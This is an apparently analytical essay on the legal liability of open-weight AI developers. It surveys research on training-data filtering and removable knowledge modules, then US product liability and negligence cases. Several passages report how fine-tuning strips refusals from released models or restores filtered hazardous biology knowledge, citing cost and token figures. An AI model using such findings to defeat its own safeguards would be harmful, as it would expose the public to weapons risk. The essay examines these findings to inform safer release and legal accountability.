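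Filtering works better in some cases than in others. It seems to have done little for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues think its success may depend on the details of how a developer does it. Model cards often omit those details, including how much text the developer removed. Current evidence suggests filtering works better for whole scientific domains than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also less capable than other open models of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them only with multiple-choice questions.

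Filtering, the most durable safeguard available, has to come before the main training, so a downstream developer who receives finished weights cannot do it. The original developer can filter, but if it has already released an unfiltered model, it has to train another from scratch while the first stays in circulation. This is a serious problem for the downstream-safeguard defence.

### What researchers added in 2026

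Much of the later research is on whether developers can filter more precisely or combine filtering with something stronger. These studies use small models, and often a harmless subject in place of a dangerous one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, by removing individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, had the medical ability that an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. Token filtering was more effective in larger models, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

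Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at medicine. They filtered out medical documents, but at regular intervals showed the model some of them and adjusted its weights to make its predictions worse. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion weights, the model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. In their smallest model, the advantage was only threefold.

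Even with twenty times more resistance, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in the main training. It is also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, even though Glarou and Jaggi were testing a stronger safeguard. The two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered version, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a larger model could answer factual questions. A claim that a safeguard survives a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little without a description of the test.

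Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, found data filtering less durable in specialised biology models. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but largely preserved their performance on other tasks. But fine-tuning on relevant data restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model they tested. Developers typically publish the weights of such models, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard.

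### Hazardous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also deprives legitimate users of the knowledge it removes. A vaccine researcher may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from everyone else, and training a separate model for each group is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposed a cheaper way to produce both versions. Its method, GRAM, concentrates each hazardous subject in a removable part of the model.

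GRAM adds small modules throughout the network, with one set for each subject. Training on virology text always updates the virology modules but only sometimes updates the shared weights. The developer can later delete those modules, which removes much of the model's virology knowledge. Roland and colleagues tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. With the modules deleted, the models did about as badly on the removed subjects as models trained on filtered data. In the main comparison, one GRAM training run replaced five runs with filtering.

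GRAM also worked better than filtering when the data was sorted imperfectly, which is hard to avoid with billions of documents. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text by subject, a filtered model performed on the subjects meant to be removed like an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. For GRAM, the figure was 60%. GRAM still left the model with considerable ability in those subjects, although part of that is probably general skill with language.

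For an open release, the developer would delete the modules before publishing the weights, so nobody who downloaded the model would get them. It could keep the full version on its servers for vetted users. Amodei mentioned the research in his July statement as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. But the evidence on tampering is thin. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. They described this as a test against a limited adversary and expected that someone with much more data or computing could recover part of what they had removed. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

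Developers have to use GRAM during the main training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea after that training, moving hazardous knowledge into added parts of the model and deleting those parts before release. This could spare a developer from having to train a new model. But the method ends with a light round of unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge left in the rest of the model, and unlearning has generally been easy to reverse.

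Filtering and removable modules are both less practical when the hazardous knowledge is also what makes a model useful. Casper and colleagues give the example of hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. The developer of the refusal-only model could probably remove much of its specialist biology knowledge and still have a product most customers would want. If it also removed the model's knowledge of software vulnerabilities, it might lose the programmers who need that knowledge to fix their code.

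## Intended use and foreseeable misuse in product liability

Safeguards that a developer could have built in before release also matter in court, because American product liability cases often depend on whether the maker passed over a safer design. A developer relying on the downstream-safeguard defence would probably reply that it intended only safe uses of the weights, and that a court should judge them by those uses alone. General Motors made much the same argument about its cars in the 1960s, at first successfully, but most American courts later rejected it.

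### Fault, defects and the meaning of "product"

Someone hurt by a product can usually sue its maker for negligence or under strict liability. A negligence claim requires proof that the maker failed to take reasonable care. A strict liability claim requires proof that the product was defective, and it can succeed however careful the maker was. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* divides defects into those of manufacturing, design and warning. It is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and does not bind any court.

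A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture. A design defect is in the blueprint, so every copy has it. A warning defect is a failure to warn users about a danger that is not obvious.

Manufacturing defects should be rare in published weights, since every download is a copy of the same file. The refusal-only model might have a design defect, because the company left expert knowledge of biology in the weights and relied on refusals that others can remove. The model might also have a warning defect if the company failed to tell downstream developers that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken those refusals.

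Even under strict liability, most courts now weigh a design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. Sharkey explains that courts saw weaker reasons for strict liability once plaintiffs began to challenge designs as well as faulty individual items.

Courts have not settled whether published weights are a product. They have traditionally separated products, which are usually physical objects, from services such as an accountant's advice. Sharkey thinks this distinction suits AI badly and that courts should instead consider whether a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. Ramakrishnan is more hesitant in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* and finds decisions on both sides. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, a federal court in California treated some features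 of social media platforms as products, while a California state court held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead. A federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). None of these cases involved weights that people download and run themselves.

Giving the weights away may also take a developer outside product liability, which covers commercial sellers and distributors. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release arguably counts as commercial if the developer uses it to promote other business. A release without any commercial motive almost certainly does not. The university that released the research base model would therefore probably escape a product liability claim, while the company that released the refusal-only model might not. Ramakrishnan is wary of extending the rules to every free release because product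 liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who built a free model into his own free app could become liable for a defect he did not create.

A negligence claim requires neither a product nor a sale. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, although courts sometimes make exceptions. A developer can therefore still face a negligence claim even if it persuades a court that model weights are not a product.

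### From *Evans* to *Larsen*

The best authority for judging a product by its intended use was *Evans v. General Motors Corporation*, a 1966 decision by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side collapsed onto him and killed him. His widow argued that General Motors should have built the car with side rails in its frame, as some competitors did.

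Two of the three judges ruled against her. They accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions, but held that the "intended purpose" of a car did not include taking part in them. They wrote that General Motors also knew people sometimes drive into water, and nobody suggested that it had to equip its cars with pontoons. They thought any duty to make cars safer in a crash should come from a legislature.

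Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and he thought a manufacturer should provide reasonable protection against accidents that it expects and that a careful driver cannot avoid. He also noted that General Motors had advertised the side rails on its 1959 Oldsmobile as "added protection against impacts on the body sides," so the company had evidently considered side impacts.

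Two years later, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, took Kiley's side in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). A head-on collision had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. General Motors again argued that it did not intend its cars to collide. The judges called this reading of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". They cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. They held that a maker that knows this must take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

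The judges also said that General Motors did not have to build an accident-proof car or one that floats, or guarantee anyone's safety. They did not find that the Corvair was defective, but sent the case back so that Larsen could try to prove it.

The Seventh Circuit abandoned its *Evans* rule in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), a case in which a truck's fuel tank ruptured in a crash and the driver died of his burns. The court acknowledged that *Evans* would decide the case for the manufacturer, but found that most courts had by then adopted the *Larsen* rule. These were federal judges predicting what state courts would do, so neither rule bound the whole country. Still, the trend toward *Larsen* was clear enough that a developer today would be unwise to rely on *Evans*.

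*Larsen* does not settle what happens when a user deliberately does harm. The Eighth Circuit kept the idea of intended use but widened it to include accidents that normally come with driving, and asking a model for help with a pathogen is not a normal accident of using a chatbot. The Seventh Circuit's *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967) is a closer comparison. A man injured by a speeding driver sued General Motors, though he did not claim that anything in the car had prevented the driver from going more slowly. The court followed *Evans* and rejected his claim. Ten years later it overruled *Schemel* to the extent that it relied on *Evans*. That removed the court's stated reason for rejecting the claim, but it did not establish that carmakers are liable for harm caused by reckless drivers.

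A developer's knowledge is easier to prove. OpenAI wrote in its gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm, and people have already stripped the safeguards from thousands of open models. In a lawsuit, these facts would serve the same purpose as the Oldsmobile advertisement. But a foreseeable harm isn't necessarily likely. Car crashes were statistically certain in 1968, whereas nobody can give a comparable probability for attacks using a particular model. A court would consider that uncertainty when deciding how much care was reasonable.

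### Applying the alternative-design test

The test for design defects in section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement does not mention intended use. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or removed the foreseeable risks, and if the maker's failure to use it leaves the product "not reasonably safe". FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that an injured person cannot win just by criticising the design, and must prove that a feasible alternative would have prevented the accident.

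Not every state requires the plaintiff to show a safer alternative design. Sharkey writes that the requirement has not been widely adopted, although other scholars count the courts differently. Ramakrishnan notes that a plaintiff in California may only have to show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the jury considers a safer alternative along with other factors. Some states also let a plaintiff argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That argument fits misuse poorly, because the product worked as the attacker expected and the victim never used it.

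Suppose a court treated the research base model as a commercial product and applied section 2(b). The university could foresee that the model would produce offensive text, and it could have reduced that risk by releasing only a version fine-tuned to be polite. But the harm is small, and researchers who study how models behave before such training need the base model, so the release would still be reasonably safe without the fine-tuning. A claim over a biological attack would fail even earlier, because the model adds almost no risk of one for a safer design to reduce.

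The refusal-only model is much harder to defend. The company releasing it can foresee that someone will remove the refusals, and the possible harm is very serious. Whether the model is defective then depends mainly on what else the company could have released.

Filtered training data is the strongest candidate for an alternative design in biology. *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering can add little to the cost of training and leave a model's other knowledge intact. The company could reply that those models were small and that filtering seems to have done little for gpt-oss. It could also argue that jurors should not treat weights as a "design." Ramakrishnan observes that developers discover a model's weights through automated trial and error, so a question about alternative designs may confuse a jury when the complaint is really that the developer tested too little. This argument is weaker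 against filtering because people choose the training data.

California jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible when the maker produced the product, so the August 2025 results would help a plaintiff much more against a model trained in 2026 than against one trained in 2023. The plaintiff would also have to show that filtering would have prevented the injury. That is plausible if the attacker was a novice who downloaded the model and asked it questions. A skilled group with good training material might have restored the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the model.

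The same model could fail the test for biology and pass it for cybersecurity, because filtering for cybersecurity would also remove knowledge that programmers need. An alternative design is less likely to be reasonable if it removes much of what customers want.

The argument that the company could have released a less capable model is weak on its own, because that is always possible, just as any fast car could have been made slower. The argument is more persuasive if the company had an earlier model that served most customers nearly as well but stayed below the company's own threshold for dangerous capability.

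Hosted access could reduce the risk while keeping all the model's knowledge. The company would answer that hosting is a different product. People who download weights can keep their data private, modify the model and keep using it whatever the provider decides, not all of which a hosted model offers.

The Restatement discusses the same difficulty with a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A toy gun that shoots water or ping-pong balls could be a safer alternative. But if realism matters so much to buyers that a court will compare only guns firing hard pellets, no safer alternative is left. The result depends on how broadly the court describes the product. Hosting is an obvious alternative if the court describes the refusal-only model as "a capable AI assistant", but if it describes the model as "a capable model that people can run and change themselves", the only alternatives are different weights.

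The narrower description suits a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server, or a researcher who studies the weights. It is less convincing for users who only want answers and could get them from a website. It is therefore uncertain whether hosting counts as an alternative design. Ramakrishnan notes that without an alternative, courts rarely find a product defective unless it is very dangerous and has little social value. A general-purpose model is too useful to fall under that exception, so a plaintiff who cannot show an alternative has little chance.

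### The decision to release

A negligence claim avoids most of this argument about what the product is. Ramakrishnan proposes asking whether a developer took adequate care in releasing the model, given what it can do and how people might misuse it. A jury could then consider whether hosting the model would have been a more careful way to supply it, how the developer tested it, and whether the developer should have released it at all.

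Gabriel Weil, another tort scholar, doubts that negligence can go so far, arguing that it covers how carefully someone carries out an activity but not the decision to engage in a dangerous one. Ramakrishnan replies with *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument, but *Lance* concerned a drug that nobody should take, whereas the refusal-only model is useful to most people and dangerous in the hands of a few. A jury would therefore still have to weigh the model's benefits against its risks. Courts do sometimes refuse to let juries second-guess a decision to make a product, and in some states a finding that the design was not defective may also defeat a negligent-design claim.

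Proof could be a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs than doctrine. A hosted model's provider can keep logs, but someone who runs weights on his own computer may leave no record of which model he used. Ramakrishnan points out that this creates a perverse incentive for developers, because the riskier form of release makes harm harder to trace. Courts sometimes accept weaker evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, and he expects this to help plaintiffs. It would not help a victim who doesn't know which of several models the attacker used.

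### What licences and warnings can do

A developer can make its intended use clear by forbidding weapons work in the licence, and this may also deter companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. But a licence is an agreement with the person who downloads the model, and the victim of an attack never agreed to it. Under the Restatement, even a disclaimer or waiver that the buyer accepted does not defeat an otherwise valid claim for bodily injury caused by a new product.

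The provider of a hosted model can enforce an acceptable-use policy by closing a user's account. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer would have to find them and sue them for breaking the licence, which is unlikely to deter a person planning to attack a hospital's network. In its policy for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI only asks users to obey the law, which they are already required to do.

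Warnings are useful mostly against accidents. A downstream developer who learns that fine-tuning can weaken refusals can take precautions. When a plaintiff sues over a missing warning, some courts presume that the user would have followed one, because this is otherwise hard to prove. That presumption makes sense for a user who wants to avoid a danger, but an attacker would ignore a warning against misuse and might learn from it what the model can do.

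Under the Restatement's commentary, a warning also does not excuse a maker for leaving in place a significant part of a risk that it could reasonably have designed out of the product. A saw needs a guard even if it comes with a warning to keep fingers away from the blade. Likewise, if filtering out hazardous biology was a reasonable alternative for the refusal-only model, the company could not defend itself by pointing out that it had advised others to add filters. That advice would help its defense more if no safer design was available, since a warning might then have been the best protection the company could offer.

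Warnings can also count against the developer, because they show that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan worries that this discourages companies from testing their models and publishing the results, which plaintiffs could use to seek punitive damages. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, for example, could help OpenAI show that it took care, but it could also help plaintiffs show that OpenAI knew of the danger. Not testing still carries a risk of liability, since a court can ask what a reasonable developer would have found out, but it leaves plaintiffs with less evidence.

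### Intended use in drug and device law

Some areas of law give a maker's purpose more weight than product liability does. In American drug law, a product's intended use helps determine whether it is a drug at all. The same plant extract may be a food when sold for flavour and a drug when sold as a cure for arthritis. Medical device law takes a similar approach, and the EU's AI Act also uses the concept of "intended purpose".

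The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to accept a seller's word about a product's intended use. It can infer that use from the product's labels, advertising, design and circumstances of sale. If a company prints "for research use only" on a vial but promises weight loss on its website, the FDA can still treat the contents as a drug. A developer that called a model a research release while promoting it as a medical adviser would be in a similar position.

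Under FDA rules, a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe its approved drug for another condition is not enough by itself to show that the company intends that use. An open-weight developer might want the same rule to apply to misuse that it knows about but does not encourage.

That protection exists alongside other safeguards. Before a company can sell a new drug, the FDA examines evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use, and a doctor usually decides who receives it. No American agency has to approve a model's weights before publication, and no professional has to decide who receives them. FDA approval also doesn't generally replace product liability. Sharkey describes the two as working together, because trials cannot reveal every effect a drug will have in a large and varied population. Companies must update their labels as evidence of new dangers appears, and lawsuits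 give them a reason to keep looking for that evidence.

### Copyright from Betamax to *Cox*

Copyright law offers open-weight developers a more attractive comparison. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony liable because people used its Betamax video recorders to copy the studios' programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of substantial non-infringing uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. But in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled against companies that had promoted their file-sharing software as a tool for infringement.

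The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of liability further in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, it received 163,148 notices linking its customers' connections to illegal copying. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

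The Supreme Court reversed the finding that Cox had contributed to its customers' infringement. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had limited liability too much. According to American Law Institute commentary, she would also have allowed liability for intentionally aiding infringement, under the older common law of aiding and abetting.

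If this rule covered physical harm, the company behind the refusal-only model would be in a strong position, because the model has many lawful uses and the company does not advertise it for weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects *Cox* to make it generally harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for what their users do. A developer whose users illegally copy songs may therefore benefit.

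It should not benefit in the same way when someone is injured. The justices were interpreting copyright law. They noted that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and they declined to go beyond their earlier decisions. For physical harm, the ordinary rule in American law is already a duty of reasonable care. Courts may limit that duty when a third party commits a crime, but they generally do not require proof that the maker wanted the harm to happen.

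The plaintiffs also blamed the defendants for different things. The music companies wanted Cox to pay for its customers' copyright infringement, while Larsen sued General Motors over the company's own decision about where to put a steering column. If the *Cox* rule had governed Larsen's case, General Motors would have won easily, because the Corvair had substantial uses that did not involve collisions and the company never encouraged drivers to crash.

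## Unfinished products and safety devices left to the buyer

The downstream-safeguard defence begins with the claim that a model's weights are an unfinished product. An open-weight developer can argue this, though General Motors never did about the Corvair. Arthur Mensch of Mistral compared models to middleware and programming languages, which other people turn into products. If courts accepted the comparison, developers could rely on a rule that protects suppliers of parts and raw materials. A different line of cases would count against developers if courts instead saw the weights as a usable machine supplied without a guard.

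### The component-parts rule

Under Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, the supplier of a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product in only two situations. The first is that the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The second is that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

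*McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (Supreme Court of Tennessee, 2001) shows why courts like the rule. Komatsu had supplied metal presses for a production line at a microwave oven factory. Each press had a light curtain, a beam that stops the line when interrupted. But the line's layout put a robot in the path of one beam, so the factory had to switch that curtain off. A worker reached past it to clear scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed the worker's hand. The worker's own expert criticised the line rather than the press.

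A federal court had already ruled for Komatsu and asked Tennessee's judges whether state law contained a component-parts rule. The judges adopted section 5 and found that every court that had considered the doctrine had accepted it. Without it, Komatsu would have to employ experts to inspect every production line that used its presses, including lines it had not helped design.

The same reasoning protects AI developers in many ordinary cases. Suppose a pharmacy chain connects a sound model to an outdated table of doses, and the chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice. The pharmacy made that mistake, and the developer had no practical way to check the table. The developer also wouldn't become liable merely by publishing instructions or answering technical questions. The Restatement's commentary does not count advice about a part as substantial participation, although helping the pharmacy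 choose the model best suited to its chatbot could count.

But the rule protects only the supplier of a sound part. When a garbage truck rolled over in Texas, the maker of the driver's seat escaped liability because the injured man's expert had testified that nothing was wrong with the seat. By contrast, Fischer (2002) cites an example from the previous Restatement in which a supplier of raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic would be liable to whoever drinks the coffee. The beans were unfinished, but the arsenic was already in them when the supplier sold them.

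Like the arsenic in the beans, the refusal-only model's expert knowledge of biology is present at release. It is in the weights before any company builds a chatbot on them. But arsenic has no use in coffee, whereas knowledge of biology is useful to many people, so whether that knowledge makes the model defective depends on the alternative-design test. The test applies even if a developer calls the weights a component. Sharkey likewise warns that developers who disclaim responsibility for downstream products may still be liable for a defective component.

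The model may also never become a component of a finished product. Someone who downloads the refusal-only model, runs it with free software and types in questions is using it more or less as the developer released it.

### Bulk suppliers and expert buyers

Courts reason similarly about raw materials. A company that sells one chemical to makers of paint, plastic and pesticide would have to study all their products to write a useful warning for every final customer. That work could make the chemical too expensive to sell, and the manufacturers already know their own products.

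The Florida Bar Journal's *The Buck Stops Here* describes a 1982 case in which Shell had sold a toxic chemical in 30-gallon containers that carried warnings. Kerr-McGee mixed it with other ingredients and sold the result under its own label in one-gallon jugs. One jug broke in a garage and exposed its buyers to the vapour. A Florida appeals court held that Shell had no duty to warn them, because Kerr-McGee had formulated, packaged and labelled the product they bought.

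The buyer's expertise strengthens the supplier's position. In litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal court in Alabama ruled for a company that had supplied silicone to the implant makers, who had changed the material substantially and were far better placed to judge the risks and warn patients. In law, a "learned intermediary" is someone between the maker and the user who knows of a danger and is responsible for passing on the warning.

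A general-purpose model has some claim to this protection. Drawing on Fischer, the Florida Bar Journal lists four situations in which courts have traditionally held suppliers of parts liable:

- The supplier also designed the finished product.
- The part had only one use.
- The part had several uses but was dangerous in most of them.
- The supplier made the part to a buyer's specifications, knowing that the design was unreasonably dangerous.

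A model that writes code, translates letters and summarises reports fits none of these. Even the refusal-only model is harmless in most uses.

Both rules depend on a competent business standing between the supplier and the public. Kerr-McGee stood between Shell and the garage, and a company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers has a similar role. When a person downloads the weights directly, there is no such business, which makes it difficult for the developer to rely on either rule. A supplier can also lose the protection if it knows much more about a risk than the buyer does. OpenAI reduced this problem for gpt-oss by publishing its findings on fine-tuning and weak system prompts. A developer that withheld such findings could not plausibly claim to have relied on its customers' expertise.

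### When someone else adds the danger

Sometimes the danger comes from a part that someone else adds. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), five companies had made pumps, turbines and other equipment for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos to work as intended, but the companies delivered much of it as bare metal, and the Navy added the asbestos later. Two veterans developed cancer. Their families argued that the companies should have warned the veterans, who could then have worn masks.

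By six votes to three, the Court held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when three conditions hold:

1. Its product requires the added part.
2. It knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses.
3. It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

The Court held that this duty does not arise merely because a maker could foresee a dangerous combination. Products can be combined in countless ways, and warning about all of them would burden companies and give users too many warnings to follow. The Court also limited its ruling to maritime law, where courts have long shown special concern for sailors.

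Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that whoever makes the dangerous part is best placed to warn about it. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would also have to warn about processed meat. The asbestos suppliers were bankrupt and the Navy was probably immune, and he suspected that the majority had been influenced by the families having no one else to sue. Victims of an AI-assisted attack could be in the same position, because few attackers could pay for the damage they cause.

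Sharkey thinks *DeVries* could extend to AI. She suggests that a company may have a duty to warn or to build safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning its image generator on child sexual abuse material. There may be good reasons for such a duty, but *DeVries* gives it little support. An image generator does not require that material to work as intended, and the Court rejected a duty based on foreseeability alone. The case also concerned only warnings, and these users would learn nothing from a warning.

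*DeVries* is more relevant to honest users who don't foresee a danger. A base model usually needs fine-tuning before it can serve customers, and ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safeguards. A developer that knows this and releases a model its users have to fine-tune is in much the same position as a company delivering a turbine that needs asbestos. A court outside maritime law would not have to follow *DeVries*, and a court that did would have to accept training data as the equivalent of a part, but warning users about the risk would cost the developer almost nothing.

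### Safety left to dealers and buyers

In all these cases the supplier provided a part or material for someone else's product. Courts have been stricter with companies that make the complete product and leave the last safety step to others.

In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964), a man who had bought a new Ford blamed its brakes for a crash. Ford tried to pass responsibility to its dealers, who made the final inspections and adjustments, so the fault might have arisen after the car left Ford. The Supreme Court of California held that this made no difference, because the maker of a completed product is responsible for its defects no matter which part of the manufacturing process it delegates. According to a summary by the law firm Severson, a later case applied the rule to Yamaha's American distributor after a motorcyclist accused a dealer of installing his throttle improperly.

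Ford chose its dealers and could give them instructions. An open-weight developer usually has no agreement with downstream developers beyond a licence, and may not know who they are. This makes it harder to say the developer delegated anything to them, but it also makes the developer's reliance on them less reasonable, since Ford at least knew that someone had the job of checking the brakes.

The closest case to the downstream-safeguard defence is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972). John Bexiga, an 18-year-old high school student, worked evenings in a factory. About 40 minutes into his first time using a ten-ton punch press, he reached in to straighten a metal disc while his foot was on the pedal, and the press came down on his hand. Havir had shipped the machine with no safety device except a guard over the flywheel.

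Havir argued that fitting guards was the buyer's job. This was the custom of the trade, and a state law required factory owners to do it. Another reason was that a press can do many jobs, which may need different guards. Two lower courts had ruled for Havir. But Bexiga's expert testified that buyers "almost never" fitted safety devices, and that one device would have suited every normal job. The device was a pair of buttons, spaced so that the operator had to keep both hands away from the press to start it. Manufacturers already fitted such buttons to larger presses.

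The court unanimously sent the case back for a new trial. It held that when a finished, ready-to-use product poses an unreasonable risk without a safety device, and the manufacturer could feasibly have installed one, the manufacturer is not immune merely because it expects someone else to install it. The judges did not want to leave such an important step to the "haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". Neither the custom nor the state law entitled Havir to assume that the factory would fit a guard.

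The judges limited their reasoning to the buttons, because they agreed that it would be impractical for Havir to supply the rails and gates that depended on the job. A jury could also find for a manufacturer if a safety device would have made the machine unusable for its intended purposes.

This distinction applies well to AI. A hospital and a children's game need different filters, and the original developer cannot write a suitable one for every application, so it can reasonably leave these filters to the companies that build the applications. But a model that will not help with a biological weapon suits nearly all applications, so the developer has much less reason to leave that protection to its customers. Removing the most hazardous biology from the training data is more like the two buttons than a made-to-measure gate, provided that it works at the model's scale and leaves the model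 useful for its intended purposes.

The developer's best defense is that the weights are an unfinished product. A New Jersey court accepted a similar defense in *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), according to the Florida Bar Journal. A sheet-metal company had made a tank to a customer's specifications, which called for holes where safety devices would go. The tank became part of a larger industrial system, but nobody installed the devices. The court held that the company had no duty to install them or to warn the system's users.

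The tank was useless until someone built it into the system, whereas the punch press needed only a die and a power supply to work. On this test, a raw base model is closer to the tank, at least for people who want a chatbot, because it has not yet been trained to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model such as gpt-oss-120b is closer to the press because it answers questions as soon as someone loads it on a suitable computer. Mistral released both kinds on the same day, so its claim that the weights were unfinished was stronger for the base model than for the instruction-tuned one.

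*Bexiga* is a limited guide to deliberate misuse, because Havir's buttons would have protected a worker from an injury that neither he nor his employer wanted. A developer could satisfy the letter of the decision by packaging a filter with the weights. This would similarly help careless adopters, but it would do little against an attacker, who can switch the filter off. The law treats removing a safeguard differently from selling a product without one, but a developer that expects people to remove the filter immediately has not made the release much safer by including it.

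### Optional equipment and the buyer who declines it

A manufacturer may sometimes leave the choice of a safety device to the buyer. New York's highest court recognised this exception in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a case in which a reversing school bus hit a driver in a bus yard. The manufacturer offered an alarm that sounds when a bus backs up, but the driver's employer had declined it because the neighbours might complain about the noise, and had told its drivers to use the horn instead.

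The court ruled for the manufacturer. In the later case of the New York Court of Appeals' *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019), the same court restated the three conditions that a manufacturer has to meet:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and is actually aware that the safety feature is available.
2. There are normal circumstances in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
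3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the feature in the particular use it has in mind.

When all three conditions hold, the buyer can judge the trade-off better than the manufacturer can. The employer in *Scarangella* knew its yard, drivers and neighbours, and the manufacturer did not.

Suppose the company behind the refusal-only model offers an optional filter for questions about dangerous pathogens. A hospital laboratory that diagnoses rare infections applies for a licence. The company checks who runs the laboratory, how it controls access and what it wants the model for. The laboratory declines the filter because it would block questions its staff have to ask every day. Meanwhile, someone using a throwaway account downloads the same model from a public repository and ignores the filter.

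| Condition | Hospital laboratory | Anonymous downloader |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the product and the available safeguard | Yes, and the company can confirm it before granting the licence | Nobody knows |
| Normal uses are reasonably safe without it | Yes, with trained staff and controlled access | Yes for most users, but the company cannot tell which ones |
| Can weigh the risks in its own use | Yes, because it knows its staff and their work | Perhaps, but he may want the harm |

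The company has a good but incomplete defence in the first case. If a laboratory employee later misuses the model, the company can show that a qualified institution made an informed decision about its own work. But an employee might copy the weights, and the resulting harm could reach people far outside the hospital. A court might also find that the company vetted the laboratory carelessly. Still, the laboratory's reputation, budget and legal duty to its patients give it reasons to decide carefully.

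For the anonymous downloader, the company can probably show only the second condition, since most people will use the model for harmless work. It has no evidence about the other two. A skilled attacker might satisfy those two better than an honest beginner, because he understands the model, knows about the filter and has thought hard about doing without it. This suggests that the exception was not meant for him. It excuses the manufacturer because the buyer can judge safety in the manufacturer's place, which an attacker is not trying to do.

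*Fasolas* concerns whether the exception applies when the buyer is not the user. Elias Fasolas rented a small construction loader with an open cab and died when a tree slid into it. The rental company had bought the loader for about $22,000 without a protective door that cost $800 to $1,000. The lower courts refused to apply the exception to products sold to rental companies. The Court of Appeals reversed and ordered a new trial of the claim against the manufacturer. It reasoned that a rental company may be able to reduce the risk by controlling who rents a machine and for what purpose. The company's employees had testified that they asked customers about the job and refused to rent the loader for unsuitable work.

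Judge Rivera dissented. She thought the exception should apply only if the person who used the machine, or someone controlling how he used it, knew enough to weigh the risk. On her reading of the evidence, Fasolas did not know enough, and the manufacturer had done nothing to make sure that renters did.

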